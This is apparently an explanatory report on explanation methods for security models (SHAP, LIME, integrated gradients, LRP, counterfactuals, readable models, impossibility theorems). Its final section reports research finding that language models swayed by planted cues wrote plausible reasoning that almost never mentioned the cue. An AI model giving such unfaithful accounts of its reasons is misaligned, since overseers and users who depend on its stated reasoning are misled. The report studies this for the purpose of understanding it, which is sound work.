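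Computing SHAP values exactly requires a score for every combination of features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Twenty features have about a million combinations, and the 135 used by one detector of malicious PDF files have about 4 × 10^40. SHAP programs therefore estimate the values. Kernel SHAP runs the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights that force the fitted line through both the starting score and the actual score, and needs far fewer queries than the full formula. There are also shortcuts for particular models. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, partly because a program called TreeExplainer can compute exact SHAP values for such models. The paper argues that investigators can defend an exact account of a model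 more easily than an approximation from outside.

### The same decision with a different reference

The blocked login has so far been compared with the owner's usual login, but it can also be compared with the usual login of another customer, who lives in the country that was unusual for the owner. That login has a known device and the same country as the blocked one, so it scores 0.20. Because the country is the same in both logins, its Shapley value is 0. The new device accounts for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.80, so its Shapley value is 0.60.

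SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, uses a third starting point, the model's average score. Suppose 10% of recorded logins come from a new device, 10% come from that country, and the two occur independently.

| Reference | Starting score | New device | Country | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's usual login | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A customer who lives in that country | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
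| The average recorded login | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0 |

The model, the attempt and the decision are the same in every row, and the arithmetic is correct in all three, but each row is useful for a different question. The first shows the owner what was odd about this login for her account. The second helps determine whether the service would have blocked a local, but it would hide from the owner the part that the country played. The third shows a developer what sets the login apart from ordinary traffic. The proof of uniqueness holds only once someone has defined "absent", so a company can choose a definition that leaves an awkward feature out of its explanations without changing the model or miscalculating anything. An explanation that gives each feature a number should therefore always state its reference.

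A sensible reference is harder to choose for some data than for others. A program that explains malware detectors may set removed features to zero, which works for a list of permissions because zero means the app does not request that permission, but zero is meaningless as the country of a login. Kernel SHAP commonly replaces removed features as if features were independent, so its explanation can depend partly on the model's scores for logins that never occur, such as one from a phone's browser on a desktop computer.

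### Gradient methods: using the inside of the network

LIME and Kernel SHAP compute an explanation by querying the network and using only its outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) calls these black-box methods, and calls methods that use the network's parameters white-box. The company that runs the network has its parameters and can use either kind, but someone who examines the service remotely may have to use a black-box method.

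The simplest white-box method computes the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. Suppose the network's score is 0.10 + 0.30a + 0.10b + 0.30ab, where *a* and *b* run from 0 (usual) to 1 (as in the blocked login). This formula gives the four scores in the table and the values between them. At the blocked login, the gradient is 0.60 for the device and 0.40 for the country. Both numbers include the whole joint effect, so they add up to 1.00 although the score rose by only 0.70.

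Gradients also miss sudden jumps in a model's output. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attack predictor that adds 0.9 when daily traffic passes a threshold of 7, plus 0.1 times the share of recent weeks with an attack. Passing the threshold has a much larger effect than recent attacks, but on either side of it a little more traffic doesn't change the prediction. The gradient for traffic is therefore zero, and the method ranks recent attacks first.

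Integrated gradients reduces this problem by moving from a reference input x′, often called the baseline, to the actual input x in a straight line and collecting the gradients on the way:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Starting from the owner's usual login, the device's gradient rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.60 and averages 0.45, while the country's rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and averages 0.25. These averages equal the Shapley values for this simple formula, but they do not for networks in general. Starting from the customer who lives in the unusual country gives 0.60 for the device and 0 for the country, so this method also depends on the reference. In practice, a program adds up gradients at perhaps fifty points on the line, and each point requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. The points in between can be unrealistic inputs, such as a device that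 is half new.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes a single backward pass through the network. It takes the output score as the total relevance, shares it among the units in the layer below, typically in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. The relevance at every layer must add up to the same total. If two units contributed 0.50 and 0.30 to a score of 0.80, they receive 0.50 and 0.30 to pass down. The user doesn't choose a reference, but LRP implies one, because Lundberg and Lee report that it is equivalent to DeepLIFT, a related method, with every unit's reference activation set to zero.

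### Counterfactual explanations: searching for the smallest change

A locked-out customer may want to know what would have let her in more than how the 0.80 is divided among the features. A counterfactual explanation shows her an input close to her own for which the model gives a different decision. The search for that input requires the original input, the desired decision, a measure of distance, and a list of the features that may change. It tries larger and larger changes until the score falls below the threshold.

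Testing each change to the blocked login on its own takes three queries. A known device lowers the score to 0.20 and a usual country lowers it to 0.40. Either change would let the login through. A usual hour leaves the score at 0.80. The company could tell the customer, "We would have accepted this login from a device you have used before."

Feature attributions are a poor way to predict how the score would change if a feature changed. A login from the usual country would score 0.40, but subtracting the country's Shapley value of 0.25 from the original 0.80 gives 0.55, which wrongly suggests that the service would still block the login. Changing the country removes its own effect and the whole joint effect, but its Shapley value includes only half of the joint effect.

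The work grows with the number of features that must change at once. The PDF detector with 135 yes-or-no features allows 135 single changes, 9,045 pairs and about 400,000 triples, so programs usually test only some of them. For a linear score, arithmetic can replace much of the search, because dividing the distance to the threshold by a feature's weight gives the change that feature needs.

A decision often has several counterfactuals, as in the login example, and they can differ widely. Phillips and colleagues note that an explanation usually presents just one. Both changes in the login example alter one fact, so neither is smaller until somebody decides how to weigh a change of device against a change of country. Rudin objects that the smallest change on paper may not be the smallest for the person concerned. Paying off $1,000 of debt to get a loan may be easy for one applicant and impossible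 for another, and the model has no information about which applicants can afford it. Counterfactuals also disclose little of the model's inner workings, which suits a company that wants to protect its intellectual property.

### From one decision to the whole model

These post-hoc methods all give local explanations, but many local results can be combined into a global one. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how the average score changes when one feature is changed in every recorded input. If nine in ten recorded logins come from known devices, changing the country to the unusual one raises the score by 0.13 on average (0.10 for known devices and 0.40 for new ones). That average is correct for the traffic as a whole but far too low for the blocked login. Drawing a separate curve for each login would show the two groups.

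Another approach selects a few typical decisions and presents their LIME explanations together. A readable model can also be trained to imitate the opaque one on all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter for a given decision, and vice versa. A method called TCAV describes the state of an image-processing network in terms of concepts people use, such as colours.

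The ICO accepts supplementary tools under conditions. Its *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* asks developers to confirm that they recognise such a tool "will not give us a full picture of the opaque model", and that they have told the staff who use it and the people affected of this limit.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would rather avoid having to explain black boxes. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equal to it, making the black box unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones.

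A model built to imitate another may rely on different factors even when their predictions agree. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict new arrests. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

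Her argument is strongest against simple models that stand in for a complex one. It applies less well to a Shapley value, which is not meant to replace the model and can be exactly right for one decision and one reference. However, "0.45 for the device and 0.25 for the country" omits the interaction, which the two-condition rule makes explicit.

Rudin also points out that a judge can see from a readable score whether it already includes the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS leaves out. Similarly, a support agent who knows that a customer is travelling could see whether the model has already taken the country into account. Rudin adds that complicated inputs lead to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and with a 1% chance of a typing error in each, about 73% of forms would contain at least one. According to Rudin, the three-rule list from Florida is about as accurate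 as COMPAS on the same data.

She concedes that readable models take more work and expertise, and that a company selling predictions may lose its profits if the model is only three lines long. She therefore discusses a mandate to enforce her rule that high-stakes decisions must use a readable model wherever one is equally accurate. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce because it requires a measurement rather than proof that no better model exists.

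### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

The usual reply to Rudin is that some tasks need an opaque model, and the login example shows how this could happen. An additive model on the usual logistic scale that matched the first three scores in the table would give the fourth login 0.60 instead of 0.80, because it cannot represent the combination. The service would still block the login at a threshold of 0.50, but not at 0.70. A developer who notices the problem can add the combination as a feature, but when thousands of features interact, such problems may go unnoticed.

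The measured gap has been small for tables of network traffic. Subasi and colleagues compared a decision tree, a linear classifier and a small neural network on two intrusion datasets. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect classification, 0 for guessing) because accuracy is misleading when nearly all the traffic belongs to one class. For example, in one test on the UDBLag data, a neural network with 0.998 accuracy flagged 131 of 635 harmless connections as attacks.

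| Dataset | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G network traffic | 0.9991 | 0.982 | 0.9992 |
| UDBLag (denial-of-service attacks) | 0.9966 | 0.944 | 0.985 |

The tree roughly ties with the network on one dataset and beats it on the other. Subasi and colleagues conclude that these datasets do not need a neural network, and the results are good evidence for that. The results are weaker evidence about readable models in general, because the researchers deliberately chose a tiny network, with two hidden layers of ten units, and they describe the available intrusion datasets as not difficult. They also trained the trees with default settings, which put no limit on depth, and drew only the top three levels, so the full trees may have been too large to read.

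Newer results do not settle whether readable models are less accurate. In 2026, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reported F1 scores (which combine missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.97 for XGBoost, 0.95 for a random forest and 0.92 for a support vector machine on the widely used CICIDS2017 data. All three models are hard for a person to read, so comparing them does not answer the question. The data may matter more than the model. Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, list labelling and feature errors that others had found in the same dataset. They rebuilt it and another dataset from the raw network packets with a different tool, and models trained on the new versions consistently did better. Corea, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable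 AI for Comparative Analysis of Intrusion Detection Models*, found that most classifiers reached 90% accuracy on a third-party benchmark, UNSW-NB15, with fewer than three critical features.

This fits Rudin's experience with a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but reading the models and then correcting the data improved it significantly.

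Outside security, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. An explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 on health survey data, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8430 for XGBoost, two strong opaque methods. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison on sixteen pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were slightly more accurate than readable models. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among readable methods for classification, so a developer cannot pick the best one in advance.

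Even a small loss of accuracy can cause many errors at scale. On the 5G data, the tree's plain accuracy was about 0.002 percentage points below the network's. At 86 million decisions a day, the tree would make some 1,600 more errors than the network, which would make roughly 34,000. Whether this difference justifies an opaque model depends on how serious an error is and on how many errors people could find and fix if they could read the model. Readable models can also be fast. The explainable boosting machine in the health study scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while one of the large pretrained models took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor.

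Readable models are less suited to input without meaningful columns. One of the malware detectors that Warnecke and colleagues study reads the raw bytecode of Android apps, in which a single byte means little to an analyst. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains for images, but thinks designers can make such networks partly readable without losing accuracy.

A company can also combine an interpretable model with an opaque one. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) shows a list of nine rules for recognising phishing websites, based on features such as the site's security certificate and traffic. The list ends with "else defer", which passes the remaining cases to an opaque model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) instead uses a tree that sends cases from its least reliable branches to a black box, and tests it on data that include spam emails.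 How many cases the interpretable part can cover depends on how much accuracy the company will give up, so a result at a single setting can mislead. An earlier study found rule lists better than trees at one setting, but the advantage did not hold across the whole range. The company still needs LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual to explain the deferred cases, which are the ones the rules could not decide reliably.

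## How accurate are these explanations when the task is security?

Explanation methods can disagree about why a model flagged a piece of code. Warnecke and colleagues applied two methods to VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerable code, after it detected a buffer overflow, a bug that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The C++ code reserved room for 50 characters and then copied 100 into it. Integrated gradients ranked a command that writes the letters to be copied as important. LIME picked the copying command instead and gave the writing command a negative value, which counts as evidence against a bug.

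Most programmers would probably prefer LIME's explanation, because the copying command is where the overflow happens. The explanation is therefore plausible, but it is faithful only if that command actually influenced the network's output. An expert can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but faithfulness is harder to check because nobody has a list of what determined the network's output.

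Explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most. Warnecke and colleagues compared the top ten features from each of six methods and found that the lists differed considerably on most of the security systems they tested. On VulDeePecker, every method produced a different list. Some of this disagreement is harmless because methods with different references measure different things, but an analyst who sees only one list cannot know that.

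### Testing an explanation without knowing the true reasons

One test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. The blocked login scored 0.80. Suppose one explanation ranks the new device first, then the unusual country, then the odd hour, and another ranks them in the opposite order.

| Features removed | Score, device first | Score, hour first |
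|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A better ranking makes the score fall faster. Warnecke and colleagues call this measure descriptive accuracy and summarise it by the area under the curve, so lower is better.

The test's weakness is that it has to replace each removed feature with something. Warnecke and colleagues set malware features to zero and replaced program instructions with one that does nothing. The network may never have seen a program with so many blanks, so the score could fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing instructions mattered. The test also favours methods that define absence in the same way. When integrated gradients uses a reference of all zeros, as it often does, the test partly repeats the comparison that the method used to produce its explanation.

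Testers can also check an explanation method by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers. This erases everything the network learned, so an explanation of its output should change completely. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) report in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, that Julius Adebayo and others tried this in 2018 and found that some gradient-based methods still drew on patterns in the input. A neat outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird", but it's worthless if a network that has learned nothing produces the same outline. Passing this test proves little, because it catches only explanations that ignore the model.

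Planting a flaw comes closest to giving testers a known correct answer against which to check an explanation. Nadeem and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and others, who put backdoor triggers into images so that a network would misclassify them. Because the trigger is the main cause of the error, a faithful explanation has to highlight it. But a security team, unlike the tester, usually doesn't know where to look.

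### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four published detectors, all of them neural networks with four to six layers.

| System | What it detects | Input | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Permissions, hardware details, suspicious calls | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 yes-or-no features | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
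| DAMD | Android malware | Raw bytecode | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerable C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

They explained the detectors' decisions with three black-box methods (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) and three white-box ones (plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP), and judged the results by six criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the score falls quickly when someone removes the top features.
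- **Sparsity:** most features get a value near zero, so that an analyst can read the rest. For one malicious app, LRP left 14 features to look at and LEMNA left 2,048.
- **Completeness:** the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input.
- **Stability:** repeated runs on the same input give the same top features.
- **Efficiency:** the explanation arrives without holding up the analyst's work.
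- **Robustness:** an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the decision by altering the input.

The averages over the four systems were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complete | Stability (1 is best) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | No | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | No | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | No | 0.279 | 4.8 |
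| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.05 |

Integrated gradients and LRP were the most accurate methods. On DAMD, only their top-ranked instructions made a real difference when removed. LEMNA did worse than LIME on accuracy, sparsity, stability and speed, although it was designed for security. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that white-box methods beat black-box ones on every criterion, but their averages do not quite support this. Plain gradients were slightly less accurate than LIME, and LIME narrowly beat integrated gradients on VulDeePecker (0.571 against 0.574, where lower is better). Integrated gradients also looks slower than LIME in the table, but the times for the black-box methods exclude creating the variants and querying the model.

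The black-box methods failed on completeness for a reason specific to security. They learn from variants of the input, so they need some variants that the model classifies differently. Removing features at random from a malicious app often makes it look harmless, but removing features from a harmless app hardly ever makes it look malicious. When all the variants are classified the same way, the explanation may be all zeros. Warnecke and colleagues counted the inputs that had fewer than 5% of their variants in the opposite class. These made up about 66% of the apps in Drebin+, 45% of those in DAMD, 14% of the PDF files and 7% of the code snippets, and most were harmless samples. This presumably makes the methods less useful for investigating why a piece of malware got through, because the model has classified that malware as harmless.

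Stability was poor too. For a Drebin+ app, two runs of SHAP shared on average fewer than three of their top ten features. For DAMD, two runs of LIME shared about two of their top fifty. More variants would probably help. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA 500 variants per input, even for apps with hundreds of thousands of instructions, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had used 5,000 for a text. The white-box methods are deterministic, so their stability score is a perfect 1. This helps an auditor who has to reproduce an explanation, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, since a program that always listed the same ten features would also score 1.

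The difference in speed matters most for large inputs. LEMNA took over eleven minutes for an average DAMD app and about an hour for the largest, compared with around a hundredth of a second for LRP.

Warnecke and colleagues judged that none of the six methods was robust, based on published attacks rather than any they ran themselves. They add that many of these attacks would need further work before they suited malware, where a small change to the input can break the program.

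Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP for anyone who has the network's parameters, and LIME for anyone who does not. An outsider can also query the model many times, train a copy on its answers and explain the copy with a white-box method. The researchers tried this with copies of one, two and three layers. The copies' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% for Drebin+ and 55% for the PDF detector. On Drebin+, the copies agreed with one another more (about 85%) than with the original. An auditor who trained several copies and relied on their agreement would therefore overestimate how closely their explanations matched the original's.

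These figures are dated, since two of the malware collections are from 2012 and 2014 and the networks are tiny by current standards. The ranking may not hold for today's detectors, but the reasons for the failures (too few variants with the other verdict, too many features for the number of queries) do not depend on the age of the data or the networks.

### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

The same study also supports using explanations, because the explanations revealed features with no real connection to security in all four systems. In the PDF detector, these included the number of boxes the size of a US letter page. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equality signs. Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, an entry in the app launcher and permission to use the internet as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have all three.

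Other features made sense but were still weak. JavaScript appeared in about 88% of the malicious PDF files and only 6% of the harmless ones, and the detector relied heavily on it. Attackers often use JavaScript, but Warnecke and colleagues point out that one who avoided or disguised it might get past the detector. The explanations for DAMD were more encouraging. In every app from the GoldDream malware family, they highlighted the same sequence of instructions, which belongs to the code that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

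Nadeem and colleagues found a shortcut that a model had learned and then fixed it. They trained a gradient boosting machine, the kind of model that XGBoost builds, on CTU-13, a public dataset with about 65 million harmless and 1.5 million malicious records of network connections. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on harmless and on malicious traffic, so guessing would give 50%. Using SHAP, they found that the model relied strongly on the destination port, the source port and the start time of each connection.

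The start time is a count of seconds since 1970, so every future connection has a value that was not in the model's training data. The model gave one harmless connection a 65% probability of being malicious. When the researchers moved the connection four weeks earlier, the model classified it as harmless with a probability of 94%. The source port is usually an arbitrary number assigned by the operating system. It looked informative only because the infected machines in the laboratory had used a small set of ports. An attacker can choose the hour of an attack, so a company would have been wrong to claim that its detector did not depend on anything an attacker can set freely.

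After Nadeem and colleagues removed both features and retrained the model, its balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. They reasonably call this an improvement, since the earlier accuracy would not have held outside the dataset. They add that several fairly popular studies had used the same faulty features.

SHAP ranked the features, but finding the shortcut also took a person who understood start times and source ports well enough to see that they should not matter. A nine-node decision tree trained on the same data also revealed the problem, because it split on start time and source port. This supports Rudin's case for readable models. But without those two features, the tree's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 58.1%, and its gap to the opaque model grew from about 3 points to 16. The shortcut had made the tree look nearly as accurate as the opaque model, and comparisons on other flawed datasets may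 mislead in the same way.

Explanations of single mistakes were harder to use. The model missed one malicious connection largely because its destination was port 3389, a remote-control port that attackers often target. This explanation made no sense until the researchers checked the training data and found that the machines using this port were mostly harmless ones. SHAP attributed one false alarm mainly to the state of the connection, which LIME gave very little weight. Across 140 explained connections, SHAP and LIME disagreed on 25.5% of the top three features.

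### When the test scores and the experts disagree

A second review with the short title *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attribution methods on system logs, PDF malware and images that an attacker had altered. It measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's value in the explanation and the drop in the model's confidence when that feature changes. Integrated gradients scored highest at 0.777, while LIME scored 0.217, SHAP 0.171 and plain gradients 0.105. These results agree with those of Warnecke and colleagues on integrated gradients and SHAP, but plain gradients did much worse here.

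The scores from their version of the randomisation test are difficult to interpret. Integrated gradients scored 0.994, which they count as nearly perfect, but they describe the score as the correlation between the explanations before and after randomising the model. If that description is literally correct, the explanation hardly changed when the model lost everything it had learned, which would be the worst result among the eight.

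Bhusal and colleagues also asked security experts to review the explanations. One alert concerned a sequence of ten log events, the first of which was a routine message about receiving a block of data. Three methods ranked this message as the most important event, while others counted it as evidence against an anomaly. The expert thought it should not have been near the top, which makes the three explanations implausible. But the network may well have relied on the message, in which case the explanations were faithful and the flaw was in the network.

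Occlusion replaces each feature with a neutral value and measures how much the output changes. It scored well on faithfulness (0.676), which is not surprising because the faithfulness test does almost the same thing. But Bhusal and colleagues gave it their lowest overall rating because its explanations of PDF malware left out JavaScript and listed features such as the time zone of the creation date and the number of letter-sized boxes. They take this as a warning that a poor explanation can get a good score.

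Another possibility is that Occlusion was accurate about a model that had learned the wrong things. If so, it received a low rating for revealing what a developer needs to know. Warnecke and colleagues had trained a similar network on the same PDF collection and found that its top features for malware included the creation time zone, which was present in 99.9% of the malicious files and 85.5% of the harmless ones. They also identified the letter-sized boxes as an artefact that the network had learned.

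No method was best on every measure. Plain gradients had the lowest faithfulness score, but the spread of their values could be used to tell altered images from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, this check had a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 93.5%. Integrated gradients showed no clear difference between altered and clean images in that test. One expert warned that an attacker who knew about the check could adapt to it.

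Both reviews criticize how researchers evaluate explanations. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75. Only 22.3% of the work helped developers check a model or its explanations, and some papers didn't address faithfulness. Only 14% included a user study, with a median of eight participants. For safety-critical uses, Nadeem and colleagues want proof that a model and its explanation are equivalent, which is not yet common practice. Bhusal and colleagues found no agreed set of measures, so two papers can both report a "faithful" method and mean different things.

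### Flaws that nobody suspects

The shortcut in the CTU-13 case had a name that a person could recognise as suspicious, but many shortcuts do not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial cues to their training data so they could verify that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether someone who did not know about the cue could detect it using each of three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, explanations in terms of human concepts, and rankings of the training examples that mattered most for a decision.

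None of the methods worked reliably. They did worst with cues that do not stand out, such as a slight blur in the background of an image. An attribution can only mark locations in the image, and a blur has no specific location, much like the sepia tone that LIME cannot express. Feature attributions also pointed to spurious cues in models that did not use them, so a suspicious explanation may lead engineers to look for a problem that does not exist.

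The question is still open. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this same task, and according to its subtitle some of them "may be effective" at finding unknown cues. That could be true even if most methods fail. Backdoors are even harder to find, because the attacker chooses a trigger meant to avoid suspicion.

### A theorem about what attributions cannot reveal

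*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that better engineering cannot remove, although such engineering might fix unstable or incomplete explanations. The theorem concerns how the output would change if a feature were slightly different, which people often want to learn from an attribution.

Suppose a login model uses only the distance between the login and the owner's home. A login from home serves as the reference, and an attempt comes from 1,000 kilometres away. A company might have trained any of the following three models.

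| Model | Score at home | Score at 1,000 km | Slightly farther away | Attribution to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | The score rises | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | The score falls | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | The score rises steeply | 0 |

SHAP and integrated gradients both assign the distance feature an attribution equal to the difference between the two scores. This attribution is correct in every row, but it is the same for A and B, which respond in opposite ways to a slightly longer distance. For C it is zero, although the model is very sensitive to distance at that point. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that raising the feature would raise the score, and a feature with zero attribution can still affect the score.

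The theorem extends this to models with many features, for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus the average output over the reference inputs. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

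The setting must also meet two conditions. Some of the reference inputs must lie outside the small range in question, as the login from home does here. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but a class of only linear models does not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

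The proof builds two models that a user would want to tell apart but cannot:

1. Choose two behaviours near the input, for example a score that rises with the feature and one that falls.
2. For each behaviour, take a model that depends only on this feature. By linearity, the feature gets the same number as in a model with no other features.
3. By completeness, that number is the output at the input minus the average output over the reference.
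4. Change each model far from the input, where the question does not apply, until both averages give the same attribution.

The user sees one number for two opposite models, and no rule for reading the number can separate them. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in the language of statistical tests. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a falling model and specificity the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

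specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rising" scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No use of the attribution can do better than either of these.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond the constructed pair, which may be a worst case and nothing like the model a company has trained. First, they show that even for a very simple family of curves, with one coefficient drawn at random, the sign of the attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Second, they ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them from security, and trained ten networks on each. To get the true answer, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly all of these tests. Gradients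 and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was clearly better than chance on images.

This finding is compatible with Warnecke and colleagues' recommendation of integrated gradients because the two groups measured different things. Warnecke and colleagues tested what happens when a feature is removed, which moves it all the way to the reference, and integrated gradients is designed to account for that whole distance. Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small changes near the input. An analyst who wants to know which parts of an app set off the alarm is asking a question closer to the removal test. An engineer who wants to know whether a thief could lower his own score by adjusting one value needs the answer to the local question, and should not infer it from an attribution.

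Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. The values do not establish that conclusion, though it may be true.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving the group one number. In the earlier login example, this could mean reporting 0.70 for the new device and the unusual country together, without dividing that number between them. *Sum-of-Parts* also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, which seems unfair, because they do offer one.

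### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the exact question and then answer it by running the model. Nadeem and colleagues did this when they moved a connection four weeks back in time. For the login model, an engineer who wants to know whether the country could change a decision can run the model once for each of the 200 countries, and the results need no interpretation.

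With a continuous feature, nobody can try every value, but random values will do if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Suppose its slope is never steeper than *L*, and the question is whether the output moves by more than ε when the feature moves by up to δ. A large enough change somewhere in the range must then extend over a stretch of it, so each random query has a reasonable chance of landing there. With *n* queries, the probability of detecting a model that is sensitive to the feature is at least

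1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never accuses a model that does not respond to the feature. With a slope limit of 1, an output change of 0.01 and a feature change of 0.05, each query succeeds with a probability of 0.4, so five queries give a detection rate of about 92%.

The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%. That is about what one would expect if all ten pixels have to succeed at once, since 0.4 to the tenth power is about one in 10,000. A company testing its own model can still run 20,000 queries, but for a hundred pixels, the same reasoning gives a number of queries with about forty digits.

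An attacker can also break the assumption about the slope. The rare browser name that let a thief in changed the score abruptly, and the scores for neighbouring names showed no sign of the change.

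## Can a language model's reasons be read from its written reasoning or its internals?

Suppose the company uses a language model to review its borderline logins. For each one, the model receives a case file of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) containing the account's history, the customer's emails to support and lines from the server log. The model works as an agent, meaning it chooses its own next step. It looks up earlier logins, checks a list of suspicious addresses, and after about twenty steps writes a 500-token report ending in "allow" or "block".

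A feature attribution could treat every token as a feature, but it would explain very little. The report has no single score to divide up, because the model computes probabilities for each token it writes. A full attribution would need a number for every pair of input and output tokens, which is 500 × 5,000, or 2.5 million, numbers. Even for the last word alone, the facts that matter are spread over many tokens. If the file mentions the customer's new phone in three places, deleting any one mention changes almost nothing, so a removal test gives all three a value near zero. Deleting a token can also reverse a fact instead of leaving it out, as with the "not" in "she did not buy a phone".

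Sequences of actions are even harder to explain. When an agent blocks an address, the word "block" depends mostly on notes the agent wrote just before, so attribution identifies a line such as "this address is on the list". An investigator wants to know why the agent checked the list and ignored the emails, a choice it made many steps earlier. She can change an early step and rerun the agent, but every later step may then change too, partly by chance.

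Researchers look for a language model's reasons in its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer, and in its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text.

### What a chain of thought contains

A language model writes one token at a time. It passes the whole text so far through its layers to choose the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. For a blocked login, the chain of thought might read: "New device, unusual country. But she told support on Monday about a new phone and a trip. Probably her. Allow."

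A model's written reasoning is useful to a support agent because it states facts, connects them, and needs little translation before the agent relays it to the customer. It is also part of the computation, because the model takes it as input for every later token. But each pass through the model's layers adds only one token to the text, so a consideration can influence the choice of every word without being stated.

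### Planting a hint and looking for it

To test whether a chain of thought gives the real reason for a decision, researchers need to know that reason already, so they add a cue to the prompt that sways the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from thirteen reasoning tasks. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models wrote fluent arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed the cue, and only one mentioned it.

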